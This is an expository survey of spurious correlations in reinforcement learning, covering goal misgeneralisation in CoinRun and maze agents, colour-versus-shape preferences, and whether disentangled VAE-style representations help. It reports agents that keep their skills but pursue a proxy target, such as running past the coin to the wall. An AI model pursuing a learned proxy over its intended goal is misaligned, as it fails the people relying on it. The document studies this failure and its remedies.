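# Spurious correlations in reinforcement learning and whether disentangled representations help when they change

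## How a chance correlation in training data ends up in an agent's policy

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Agents often fail when something in their surroundings changes. One reason is a spurious correlation, in which two features occur together in the training data although the task does not depend on a causal link between them. The agent learns to act on the feature that merely accompanied the right behaviour, and the mistake goes unnoticed until the correlation no longer holds. One proposed remedy is a disentangled representation, an internal code that represents each underlying property of a scene separately.

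### Two carts

An agent has to swing a pole upright by pushing the cart it is hinged to along a track. Dunion, McInroe and colleagues (2023), in *Conditional Mutual Information for Disentangled Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, built a version of this task with two carts, A and B, whose poles differ in length, so the best way to push A is not the best way to push B. Each episode (one full run of the task) uses one of the two carts, chosen at random with equal probability. Cart A is blue with probability 0.95 and green with probability 0.05, and these probabilities are reversed for cart B. Colour has no effect on how either cart moves.

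The agent never receives the fact "this is cart A". At each time step $t$ it receives an observation $o_t$, here an image. A neural network called the encoder turns the image into a short vector of numbers, the representation $z_t = f_\theta(o_t)$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable weights. The policy $\pi$ then picks an action from that vector, $a_t \sim \pi(z_t)$. The environment answers with a reward, and the total over an episode is the return. Training adjusts the encoder and the policy to make the expected return as large as possible, usually with later rewards counting for a little less:

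$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big], \qquad 0 \le \gamma < 1.$$

Here $s_t$ is the true state of the scene. Pole length, colour and position are examples of factors of variation, the underlying properties that together determine the image.

The formula can make the policy depend on any feature that predicts which pushes lead to more reward, not just pole length. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey by da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues, describes a hypothetical self-driving car that trains in sunny California, learns that a blue sky means it is safe to accelerate, and then has to drive in overcast Seattle.

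### Where the correlation comes from

In the cart task the experimenters planted the correlation on purpose. Outside the laboratory it can arise in at least three ways.

The simplest cause is limited coverage, meaning that some combinations of features are missing from the data or rare. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) examined Open X-Embodiment, which pools over a million robot episodes from many separate collections, each with a narrow range of scenes and tasks. To isolate the effect, they fine-tuned a robot policy on two batches of real data. One batch always paired camera viewpoint A with instruction C, and the other always paired viewpoint B with instruction D. When they gave instruction D from viewpoint A, the robot carried out C. This policy learned by imitating demonstrations rather than from reward, but the same kind of gap can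 occur in reinforcement learning data.

Newer robots still have this problem. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) describes the same confusion between the commanded task and the task that usually accompanied the view. A partial correlation can also cause errors. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a robot had to pull a book off a shelf, sideways or upwards depending on whether another book lay on top. Both motions were equally common in the demonstrations, but each appeared more often with one background colour. Against the white background, the robot succeeded 44% of the time, often pulling sideways and bringing the upper book down. After the researchers traced the demonstrations responsible and rebalanced the data, it succeeded 84% of the time.

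A hidden common cause, or confounder, produces correlations that more data of the same kind will not weaken. *Seeing is not Believing* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car that sees heavy traffic in daylight and light traffic at night. Brightness and traffic do not cause each other. Both result from the sun and daily human activity, which the car does not observe. If a special event fills the roads after dark, the car meets a combination that might be almost absent from even a million hours of ordinary driving.

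One source of spurious correlations is specific to reinforcement learning. The agent's own behaviour can create them, because its actions determine what data it sees next. For example, as an agent gets better at reaching a goal, its position becomes correlated with the goal's position. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) call this policy confounding in *Bad Habits*. Their agent sees a green or purple signal at the entrance to a maze and must walk to the goal of the same colour at the far end. Once trained, it takes a different path for each colour, so it can work out the correct goal from its location and no longer needs to remember the signal. When the researchers put ice in the middle of the maze, which pushed the agent from one path onto the other, it could no longer pick the right goal.

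In that experiment, the return in the icy maze rose and then fell during training with PPO, a common algorithm that learns only from what its current policy does. The fall came as the agent settled on its two paths. DQN, which also learns from stored older experience, kept performing well in both mazes when the store held 100,000 experiences, but got worse in the icy maze when it held only the latest 10,000.

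*Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) quantifies this feedback for an agent that must fetch a key near one end of a corridor and carry it to a door at the other. If the agent chooses the best action only half the time, it already has the key on 83.2% of its visits to cell 6, near the door. At 70% the figure is 98.2%, and at 90% it is 99.9%. So the correlation between being at cell 6 and having the key strengthens as the agent becomes more competent. This does not happen with planted correlations such as the one in CoinRun, a video game in which the coin always lay at the right-hand wall during training.

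### Why reward does not remove the shortcut

Suppose the agent in the cart example has mastered both ways of pushing and only has to choose between them. A policy that chooses by colour is right when the cart has its usual colour, which happens in 95% of training episodes. If each cart later becomes equally likely to be blue or green, this policy is right 50% of the time, and if the correlation reverses, 5% of the time. A policy that chooses by pole length is right in every episode in all three cases.

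This calculation is idealised. A real policy can use both features at once, the wrong pushes may still earn some reward, and the pole's motion gives hints about its length, so measured returns will not fall in the ratio 95 to 50 to 5. The calculation does indicate the direction in which returns change and how little the training score reveals.

Reward favours pole length over colour, but only weakly. Switching from colour to pole length gains at most five episodes in a hundred, and only once the encoder has learned to measure a pole. Colour is probably easier to learn, and Xing and colleagues point to evidence that neural networks learn simpler patterns first. Meanwhile, most of the data in every update fit the colour rule. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) cites an older result from supervised learning that training on average error encourages reliance on spurious features, with failures concentrated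 in the minority of cases where the correlation breaks. With a 100/0 split, reward no longer favours pole length at all, since both policies earn the same return in every training episode.

How much those rare cases count depends partly on the training signal. In the key-and-door corridor, stepping towards the door from cell 6 is worth 1 with the key and 0 without it. Training on these raw values changes the agent's policy strongly in the common case and not at all in the rare one. Many algorithms instead use the advantage, which is the value of an action minus the average value of the situation as the agent represents it. For an agent that moves at random and represents only its location, the advantages are +0.305 with the key and −0.695 without, so the rare case counts more than twice as much as the common one. In Suau's experiments, PPO agents coped with a change that forced them off their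 usual route if they had trained on advantages, but not if they had trained on raw values. Most PPO implementations rescale the advantages within each batch, and in the corridor this rescaling removed the benefit, which may be why PPO failed in the icy maze. These results all come from three small grid worlds designed to expose the problem, and Suau draws no conclusion about larger ones.

### Changed correlations and unseen values

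Two different things can happen to the carts' colours after training. Blue and green may stay but go with different carts, which is a correlation shift. Or a purple cart may turn up, which is an unseen-value shift. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (2021) and Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, drew this line for image classifiers at about the same time, and Ye and colleagues gave it a formula. Let $p$ be the training distribution, $q$ the test distribution, $z$ a feature that does not cause the correct answer $y$, $S$ the set of values of $z$ that occur in only one of the two distributions, and $T$ the set that occur in both. For a feature with separate values, such as colour, their definitions (they call unseen-value shift "diversity shift") become

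$$D_{\text{div}} = \tfrac12\sum_{z\in S}|p(z)-q(z)|, \qquad D_{\text{cor}} = \tfrac12\sum_{z\in T}\sqrt{p(z)q(z)}\sum_y |p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)|.$$

Correlation shift and diversity shift both range from 0 to 1. For the carts, reversing the correlation gives a correlation shift of 0.9, and making colour uninformative gives 0.45. The diversity shift is 0 in both cases. Painting every test cart purple gives a diversity shift of 1 and a correlation shift of 0.

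Ye and colleagues found that none of the specialised training methods they tried consistently beat plain training on both kinds of shift. Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) evaluated more than 100,000 image models in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, and their results were more encouraging. Methods that helped with one shift tended to help with others, but spurious correlation was the hardest shift, even when 1% of the training data were counterexamples. Neither study involved reinforcement learning.

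Much of the evidence that people cite for disentanglement comes from tests of unseen values, not changed correlations. *Disentangled Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, an overview from Dunion's research group, describes the group's earlier method, TED, which was tested by training on a limited set of colours and then switching to new ones. Such a test can show that an agent tolerates a purple cart, but not what it does when cart A is green. The later work with the two carts changed the correlation and tested unseen colours separately.

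### Mutual information and conditional mutual information

Mutual information (MI) measures how much knowing one variable tells about another:

$$I(X;Y)=\sum_{x,y}p(x,y)\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}.$$

Mutual information (MI) is zero exactly when two variables are independent. With base-2 logarithms, its unit is the bit. In training, the MI between colour and cart is about 0.71 bits, out of the 1 bit needed to identify the cart with certainty. When colour is uninformative, the MI is zero. After a reversal it is 0.71 bits again, because MI measures the strength of a dependence but not its direction, and green now indicates cart A as reliably as blue did in training.

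*When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), a study of robots that follow spoken or written commands, states that a shortcut requires the mutual information (MI) between the task and some irrelevant visual cue to be above zero in training. Xing and colleagues use MI to explain why policies trained on pooled robot data tend to learn shortcuts. If two equally large batches share no viewpoints and no object positions, the MI between viewpoint and position, as a fraction of their average entropy, is $4/(C+4)$, where $C$ is the total entropy, or variety, of viewpoints and positions within the batches. With a single viewpoint and a single position per batch, $C=0$ and the fraction is 1. With four equally common values of each per batch, $C=8$ bits and the fraction drops to a third. But the MI stays at one bit, because the viewpoint still reveals which batch an episode came from. It falls only if the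 batches share some viewpoints or positions.

Conditional mutual information (CMI) measures how much one variable tells about another once a third is known:

$$I(X;Y\mid Z)=\sum_{x,y,z}p(x,y,z)\log\frac{p(x,y\mid z)}{p(x\mid z)\,p(y\mid z)}.$$

It is zero exactly when $X$ and $Y$ are independent given $Z$. The variables that take the place of $Z$ form the conditioning set.

The traffic example, with invented numbers, shows the difference between MI and CMI. By day, the road is bright with probability 0.9 and busy with probability 0.9. By night, both probabilities are 0.1. Brightness and traffic vary independently within the day and within the night. Someone who does not know whether it is day or night should expect a busy road 82% of the time when it is bright and 18% when it is dark, so the MI is well above zero. Someone who knows it is day should expect a busy road 90% of the time, bright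 or not. Brightness and traffic are independent once the time of day, their common cause, is known, so the CMI is zero.

### What a disentangled code might change

In a disentangled representation, each factor of variation has its own component or group of components in the vector $z_t$. Researchers usually train the encoder to do this by adding an auxiliary task, which is an extra loss used alongside the loss of an existing reinforcement learning algorithm (the base algorithm).

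The argument for disentangled codes is that a new colour changes only the colour component, so the policy can still use the other components, which keep familiar values. In an ordinary, entangled code, the new colour can change every number in the vector, including those the policy uses to work out the pole's length. If this argument is right, an agent with a disentangled code should have better zero-shot performance, meaning that it does better in the changed environment before any further training there.

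Correlated factors make a disentangled representation hard to learn. Most methods train its components to be independent by pushing their mutual information (MI) towards zero. But colour and pole length share 0.71 bits in the training data, so two components that each encode one of these factors accurately cannot be independent. Dunion and colleagues argue that such methods will put both factors into the same component, which then changes whenever the colour does. Their own method, CMID, pushes conditional mutual information (CMI) towards zero instead.

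Even a perfectly disentangled representation still contains colour, so the policy can give it as much weight as the reward supports, which in training is a great deal. A separate colour component might even make the shortcut easier to find. Disentanglement helps under a correlation shift only if it makes the pole-length rule easier to learn from the 5% of episodes in which colour misleads. Results from image classifiers give some reason to doubt that it will help. The models in *Even Small Correlation and Diversity Shifts Pose Dataset-Bias Issues* (2023) learned the robust features whether the bias in their training data was strong or weak, but still used the spurious ones whenever the test images contained them.

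## CoinRun: agents trained with the coin always at the right-hand wall

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left end of a level and must get past obstacles to reach a coin at the right end. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to measure how well agents perform on levels they did not see in training. A program generates each level from a number, so the supply of new levels is unlimited. A level ends when the character gets the coin, dies by touching an obstacle, or reaches 1,000 time steps. Only the coin gives a reward. Because the coin is always at the far right, getting the coin and going right require the same moves.

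In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on the ordinary game, where the coin is always at the right-hand wall, with a reward of 10 for the coin and 0 for everything else. They then tested the agents on levels where the coin lay at a random spot within reach. The agents still avoided obstacles competently, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The behaviour was the same across ten training runs that differed only in their random starting conditions.

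Too little training does not explain this. In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the first version of the work, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained each agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps. The terrain and obstacles varied from level to level, but the coin was always at the end.

### Coins collected by accident

An agent that runs right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so its success rate overstates how much it responds to the coin. Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent would collect a coin it could not see. Their trained agents missed the coin less often than this baseline, which suggests the coin had some effect on them. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm and a network with memory, and found that their agent earned nearly the same reward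 whether the coin was visible or not.

*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) reports that a normally trained agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, while a policy that just cycled through three rightward moves got it in 55.50%. Without that baseline, the trained agent's score would look like partial success. Armstrong and colleagues think its extra 3.63 percentage points could come entirely from its skill at avoiding monsters and pits. In one level the agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin in plain view behind it.

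### Keeping the skill but missing the target

Langosco and colleagues distinguish two ways an agent can fail in a changed environment. In a capability generalisation failure, the agent loses its skill, and in CoinRun it dies or gets stuck. In their conference slides, they give the example of an agent whose images have altered contrast. In goal misgeneralisation, the agent keeps its skill but uses it to go to the wrong place.

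Goal misgeneralisation can do more damage than a loss of capability. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that was rewarded for visiting coloured spheres in the right order and learned to do this by following an expert. When they flipped its view upside down, it got stuck and did nothing coherent. When they replaced the expert with a guide that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed the guide and accumulated negative reward.

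"Goal" here describes behaviour and implies nothing about desires. Langosco and colleagues define it by comparing two explanations of a trajectory $\tau$, the record of what the agent did:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

$R$ in the first sum runs over rewards that the agent might be maximising. In the second sum, $d$ runs over policies not optimised for any reward. The weights $\eta$ are prior probabilities. An agent shows goal misgeneralisation if its test reward is low and $p_{\text{agt}}$ is on average larger than $p_{\text{dev}}$, meaning that some goal explains its behaviour better than no goal does. The researchers calculated these quantities only for a small grid world, and in CoinRun they relied on observing the agents' behaviour. Shah and colleagues also require that the agent could do the intended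 task in the new setting after a little further tuning.

Langosco and colleagues say this failure can occur only under two conditions. Training must be varied enough to teach skills that carry over, because otherwise agents tend to memorise sequences of actions. There must also be a proxy, another target that correlates with the intended one in training but much less so, or negatively, at test. Most realistic tasks probably meet both conditions, but the failure isn't guaranteed, since a lot depends on which target the network and algorithm learn more easily. Koch and colleagues suspect that the CoinRun agents learned to go right, rather than to get the coin, because "go right" is such a simple rule for choosing actions.

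### Random coins in 2% of training levels

Langosco and colleagues then placed the coin at random in some training levels. Doing this in 2% of levels, or about 2,000 in 100,000, greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation, and larger shares reduced it further. They published the failure rates only as a graph. In the 2021 version, which covers shares of 0, 2, 3, 6 and 11%, the failure rate at 2% is roughly a third of the rate at zero.

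Surprisingly few levels were enough. If an agent that ignores the coin still hits it in 55% of the random levels, as the rightward-moving policy did, the agent misses the reward in fewer than one training level in a hundred. This is a weaker incentive than in the cart task, where colour is misleading in five episodes out of a hundred.

Putting random coins in a few training levels also changes what the test measures. An agent trained only on the ordinary game meets coin positions at test that it has never seen, so the test is partly an unseen-value shift. An agent trained with some random coins has already seen coins in the middle of levels, so the test mainly changes how often they appear there, which is much closer to a pure correlation shift.

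Shah and colleagues got a similar result by moving the coin a shorter distance in many more levels. When they trained the agent with coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20% of the level, it later collected coins placed anywhere, in results averaged over ten seeds. Perhaps an agent that has to aim for a coin near the wall learns to recognise coins in general, though they did not test this explanation.

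The results were less encouraging in a maze game, where Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. They then trained mice with the cheese placed randomly within a region around the corner, and enlarged the region from one experiment to the next. As the region grew, the mice got better at finding cheese placed anywhere in the maze, but they kept using location as a proxy for the cheese until the region was quite large.

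Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, point out that the CoinRun experiments didn't test any share of correlation-breaking levels between 0 and 2%. In their own grid mazes, they varied this share from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. With ordinary training, a mouse that usually found cheese in the corner kept failing until the share reached about 10%. About 1% was enough when the cheese usually lay on a dish and the mouse could learn to look for the dish instead, so 2% is not a general threshold.

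They also prove that a small share leaves room for the failure. Let the return in each level lie between 0 and 1, and let $\alpha$ be the share of training levels in which the proxy and the intended target differ. A policy that pursues the proxy perfectly does as well as possible in all the other levels, so

$$V(\pi_{\text{proxy}})\;\ge\;\max_\pi V(\pi)-\alpha,$$

where $V$ is the average return in training. If training stops at any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best, and $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, it can stop at the proxy policy. The theorem does not predict that it will.

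Their remedy is to train on the levels where the agent has the most to gain. The regret of a policy $\pi$ in a level $\theta$ is the return that it misses there:

$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta).$$

An adversary, a second program, selects training levels where the agent's regret is high. If the mouse always runs to the corner, its regret is high on levels with the cheese elsewhere, so it trains on more of them. In theory, a policy whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum also comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best return on any mix of levels.

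All the regret-based methods worked in the corner maze when 1% of levels broke the correlation. The strongest worked in all three games at every nonzero share of such levels the researchers tried, but it used an exact calculation of the best possible return, which is rarely available. In a harder game with keys and chests, the same method did worse than ordinary training when it used an estimate of the best return. When no levels broke the correlation, the adversary had none to select, so the approach worked only if the program that edited levels could create some.

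### Yellow lines, yellow gems and red lines

In CoinRun and the corner maze, the proxy was a direction or a place. Langosco and colleagues also tested two visual features, colour and shape, against each other. They trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding cases where the red line blocked the way to the gem). Whether this is a mistake depends on whether the designer wanted the agent to seek the colour or the shape, since training on a yellow line is consistent with either goal. In the 2021 version, an agent trained on a yellow gem almost always chose a yellow star over a red gem.

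Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents and found that a preference for colour over shape does not explain these networks' behaviour. They first noticed that the game shrinks its images before the agent receives them, which made line-shaped objects vanish about half the time and gems only about a fifth of the time. So they redrew the objects, simplified the mazes and trained 100 agents to find a yellow line, changing only the random seed. Most still chose a yellow gem over a red line, but many chose a green line over a yellow gem.

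The reason seems to be how computers store colour. The network receives an image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is red plus green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line using only the red grid or only the green one. In the green grid, a green line looks just like a yellow one. Which grid an agent uses is arbitrary and can change with the seed. In a version with black backgrounds, an agent's choice between a green and a red line accounted for 56% of the variation in how often it chose the yellow gem over the red line. Some agents did not fit the pattern, so shape may also have affected their choices.

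Later work found the opposite preference. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find objects in mazes, some with one goal and some with two goals in succession, and then offered them pairs of objects. Shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour did, and they preferred crosses most strongly. Their choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young used some of each agent's choices to score the objects, and for 90% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often.

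They also built a model of how such preferences form, in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. In a simplified case, the agent starts with no preferences and never confuses one feature with another. Let $c^2$ be the rate at which the network learns colour and $s^2$ the rate at which it learns shape. Training on a yellow line then gives

$$\frac{v(\text{yellow gem})}{v(\text{yellow line})}=\frac{c^2}{c^2+s^2}, \qquad \frac{v(\text{red line})}{v(\text{yellow line})}=\frac{s^2}{c^2+s^2}.$$

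Both features gain value from the same rewards, and the one the network learns faster gains more. The full model, which allows for confusion between features, fitted the agents better.

Features of the first goal also kept some of their value after the agents trained on the second. When the two goals shared a feature, the agents learned to value the second goal's other feature much less than they otherwise would have. An early shortcut might therefore make the right feature harder to learn later, in which case placing coins randomly would work best from the start of training. Brown and Young did not test this, and they used only one type of network and one seed per agent.

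### What the network keeps about the coin

These experiments demonstrate the failure and a remedy that changes the data, but none of them tested a disentangled representation. Two findings about the internals of CoinRun agents are still relevant to whether disentanglement could help.

Langosco and colleagues trained agents with two parts, an actor that chooses the moves and a critic that estimates how much reward is still to come. The training algorithm uses the critic's estimates to improve the actor. The two parts learned different proxies. The actor learned to move right, while the critic learned to value the end of the level. When the researchers traced which pixels most affected the critic's estimate, the end wall stood out, and the coin did so only occasionally. The actor and critic share one encoder, so a representation does not determine which shortcut the parts that use it will learn.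 This would presumably also be true of a disentangled representation.

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a CoinRun agent hand control to an expert when it was uncertain. This improved the agent's results, but the agent mostly handed over control after reaching the right-hand wall and finding no coin there, and rarely did so when it came across a coin in the middle of a level.

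To see how much the choice of when to ask for help could be improved, Trinh and colleagues trained two programs on the test levels to decide when the expert should take over. One received the raw image and called the expert 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it was not. The other received the agent's internal representation, taken from the network's second-to-last layer. It called the expert 6.1% of the time with the coin visible and 13.4% without, mostly near ledges. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent's representation does not contain the coin at all. The evidence is indirect, and earlier layers may still register the coin. If this suggestion is right, separating the factors in that representation would not help, because the coin is not among them. An auxiliary task would first have to make the encoder keep it.

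### A reported fix without new rewards

Armstrong and colleagues tried to correct the agent after normal training, using a proprietary algorithm called ACE. The agent first explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, without receiving any reward, and saved images from the first 50 time steps of each. ACE compared these images with rewarded and unrewarded ones from training and produced two guesses about what had earned the reward. One guess matched reaching the right-hand end, and the other matched getting the coin. A person looked at an example image for each guess and picked the coin. The agent then trained for another 100,000 time steps on levels with randomly placed coins, with the chosen guess as its reward.

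It collected the coin in 71.70% of 50,000 test levels, compared with 59.13% for the normally trained agent. A version without the human choice, which maximised the average of the two guesses, reached 65.42%. The improved agent also turned back for coins that it had passed. The best agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels, although the paper's subtitle is "Solving Goal Misgeneralisation". The agent had also practised on the new kind of level before the test, so this is not zero-shot performance. Armstrong and colleagues did not compare it with an agent trained on the true reward in those levels, so it is unclear how many of the remaining misses come from pursuing the wrong target and how many from dying on the way.

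## Image models trained on correlated factors

The CoinRun agents learned their internal codes from reward. Most disentanglement research instead trains an encoder on images, without actions or rewards, and checks whether each factor of variation gets its own component of the code. In this simpler setting, researchers can see how correlated factors affect the code before any policy uses it.

### How a variational autoencoder learns a code

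The usual starting point is the variational autoencoder (VAE), a 2014 method that *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) explains at length. It consists of two neural networks that train together. For each image $x$, the encoder outputs a mean $\mu_i$ and a spread $s_i$ for every component $i$ of the code. The program then draws a value at random around that mean, $z_i=\mu_i+s_i\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is noise from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The second network, the decoder, tries to rebuild the image from the resulting vector $z$. Training adjusts both networks to maximise

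$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid x)}\big[\log p_\theta(x\mid z)\big]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second contains a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it compares the encoder's output $q(z\mid x)$ with a fixed reference distribution, the prior $p(z)$, in which the components are independent and each follows a bell curve. An ordinary VAE has $\beta=1$. In *β-VAE*, Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017) raised $\beta$ above 1 to get more disentangled codes.

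The KL term penalizes information. A component with mean 0 and spread 1 for every image carries no information and adds no penalty. To make a component carry information, the encoder has to vary its mean between images or shrink its noise, and both increase the penalty. In *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018) trained an ordinary VAE and a β-VAE with $\beta=150$ on images of a blob that varied only in its horizontal and vertical position. The ordinary VAE encoded the two coordinates in four components, while the β-VAE used two.

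Burgess and colleagues also suggested why a component might line up with a single factor. They gradually raised the amount of information a simplified model could encode about images of small white shapes. Below 5 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), the model encoded only position. As the limit rose, it added size, then shape and rotation. Because some factors warrant more information than others, and the encoder sets the noise separately for each component, giving each factor its own component is efficient.

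A high $\beta$ also makes the rebuilt images lose fine detail, which could matter to an agent whose reward depends on something small, like a coin. Other variants, such as FactorVAE and β-TCVAE, penalise dependence between components more directly. They penalise total correlation, which extends mutual information (MI) to more than two variables and is zero exactly when all of them are independent.

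### Images alone cannot guarantee disentanglement

Independent components are not always disentangled. Suppose the blob's horizontal position $a$ and vertical position $b$ are independent and each follows the standard bell curve. Then the two diagonal coordinates

$$u=\frac{a+b}{\sqrt2},\qquad w=\frac{a-b}{\sqrt2}$$

are also independent and follow the same bell curve. A decoder that works from $u$ and $w$ can produce exactly the same images, equally often, as one that works from $a$ and $b$. But moving the blob sideways changes both $u$ and $w$.

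Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved a general version of this in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. For any two or more independent factors whose distribution has a density, there are infinitely many ways to mix every factor into every component of a code without changing the distribution of the images. So a method that receives only images, each drawn independently from the same distribution, cannot determine which code is the disentangled one. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that even infinite data would not help.

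The theorem doesn't rule out success in practice, because a method may happen to favour codes that match the structure of real images. To see how often this happens, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven datasets. The random seed and settings mattered more than the choice of method, and the researchers found no reliable way to pick out good models without labels.

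### Why correlated factors favour an entangled code

All of this assumes that the true factors are independent. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager et al., 2021) gives the example of foot length and body height, which are correlated even though it is easy to imagine changing one without the other.

Let $h$ be height and $f$ foot length, both scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, with correlation $r$. If they jointly follow a bell-shaped distribution, these two components are independent and match the VAE's prior exactly:

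$$z_1=\frac{h+f}{\sqrt{2(1+r)}},\qquad z_2=\frac{h-f}{\sqrt{2(1-r)}}.$$

One component is overall size and the other is height relative to foot length, so both mix the two factors, height and foot length. A disentangled model would have a separate component for each factor, but because its prior treats them as independent, it would generate tall people with tiny feet far too often.

Proposition 1 of Träuble and colleagues generalises the example. It assumes that the true factors $c$ are correlated, that the model's prior treats its components as independent, and that a smooth, reversible function turns one distribution into the other. Under these assumptions, a model can fit the data perfectly only if its code is entangled.

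The proof compares the true distribution of the factors, $p^*(c)$, with the distribution $p_\theta(c)$ that the model implies when its components follow the prior. The model's average log-likelihood, which measures how well it fits the images, falls short of the best possible value by

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(p^*(c)\,\|\,p_\theta(c)\big).$$

The shortfall is zero only if the two distributions are the same. In a disentangled model, each factor depends on just one component, and the components are independent, so the implied factors are independent too. The true factors are correlated, so the model's shortfall must be above zero. An entangled model can reach zero by mixing the factors so that the implied distribution matches the true one.

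For two factors, a disentangled model's smallest possible shortfall is their mutual information. The proposition covers continuous factors, but the same reasoning applies to the two carts, where colour and pole length share 0.71 bits. A model with an independent prior that separated the two would fall short by at least 0.71 bits per image.

This is a worse problem than the impossibility result. With independent factors, infinitely many entangled codes achieve the same likelihood as the disentangled one, but with correlated factors, some entangled codes achieve a higher likelihood. Real VAEs maximise only an approximation to the likelihood, and their variants change the objective further, so experiments are needed to show how much this matters.

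### What the models encoded

Träuble and colleagues made pairs of factors correlate by drawing some combinations of values more often than others. Let $d$ be the gap between the two values when both factors are scaled to run from 0 to 1. The probability of drawing a combination was proportional to

$$e^{-d^2/(2\sigma^2)},$$

so matching values were the most common, and a smaller $\sigma$ means a stronger correlation. The researchers set $\sigma$ to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7, and also used data without any correlation. A pair of values half the range apart ($d=0.5$) is about 4% as common as a matching pair at $\sigma=0.2$, 46% at 0.4 and 77% at 0.7. All other factors varied independently.

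The images came from three standard datasets: Shapes3D (computer-generated scenes with a single object), dSprites (white shapes on black) and MPI3D (pictures of a robot arm). For each dataset and correlation strength, the researchers trained 180 models, using six VAE variants with six settings each and five seeds per setting, for a total of 2,880. They used the other 1,380 of the study's 4,260 models to test a repair.

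To measure entanglement, they trained a classifier to predict each factor from the code and recorded how heavily it relied on each component. The score for a pair of factors is roughly the highest level of reliance at which the two still share a component. In the table, the first number is the average score for the correlated pair, and the second is the median for the other pairs.

| Correlated pair | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | No correlation |
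|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D: object size and viewing angle | 0.38 / 0.09 | 0.26 / 0.09 | 0.13 / 0.09 | 0.08 / 0.08 |
| Shapes3D: object colour and size | 0.29 / 0.07 | 0.28 / 0.07 | – | – |
| Shapes3D: object colour and viewing angle | 0.25 / 0.10 | 0.23 / 0.09 | – | – |
| dSprites: orientation and horizontal position | 0.17 / 0.13 | 0.16 / 0.13 | 0.14 / 0.13 | 0.11 / 0.13 |
| MPI3D: two joints of the robot arm | 0.20 / 0.16 | 0.19 / 0.16 | 0.17 / 0.15 | 0.16 / 0.15 |

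Stronger correlation increased entanglement in every dataset, but the effect was large only in Shapes3D. For the robot arm, the score rose only from 0.16 to 0.20. The strongly correlated Shapes3D models typically learned the kind of code expected from the foot-length example. One component followed size and viewing angle as they rose together, and another captured departures from that pattern.

Models with entangled representations could still handle new combinations of factors. Träuble and colleagues tested the most disentangled of the 180 models trained with size and angle correlated at $\sigma=0.2$ on combinations that had essentially zero probability in training, such as a large object at a small viewing angle. The model reconstructed these images well. In a plot of its two entangled components, lines of equal size and lines of equal angle formed a slanted grid, and the new images fell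 where they would if the grid were extended. Four other models, trained with object colour as one of the correlated factors, showed a similar pattern.

The researchers judged these few models by eye, and all were among the best of their group. Still, the result slightly weakens the case for disentanglement, since an entangled code may keep the information an agent needs after a correlation shift. In experiments with a robot finger, some of the same researchers studied whether a policy can use that information.

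### Repair with a few labels

The first repair is applied after the model has been trained. Träuble and colleagues used a small set of images, labelled with the true values of the two correlated factors, to find the two entangled components. They then fitted a linear regression to predict the factors from those components, and replaced the components with the predictions.

With 100 labels, about 0.02% of those available for Shapes3D, the entanglement score for size and viewing angle fell from 0.38 to 0.17 at $\sigma=0.2$, and from 0.26 to 0.10 at $\sigma=0.4$. More labels helped little. With 10,000, the score at $\sigma=0.2$ was still 0.15, about twice that of the other pairs.

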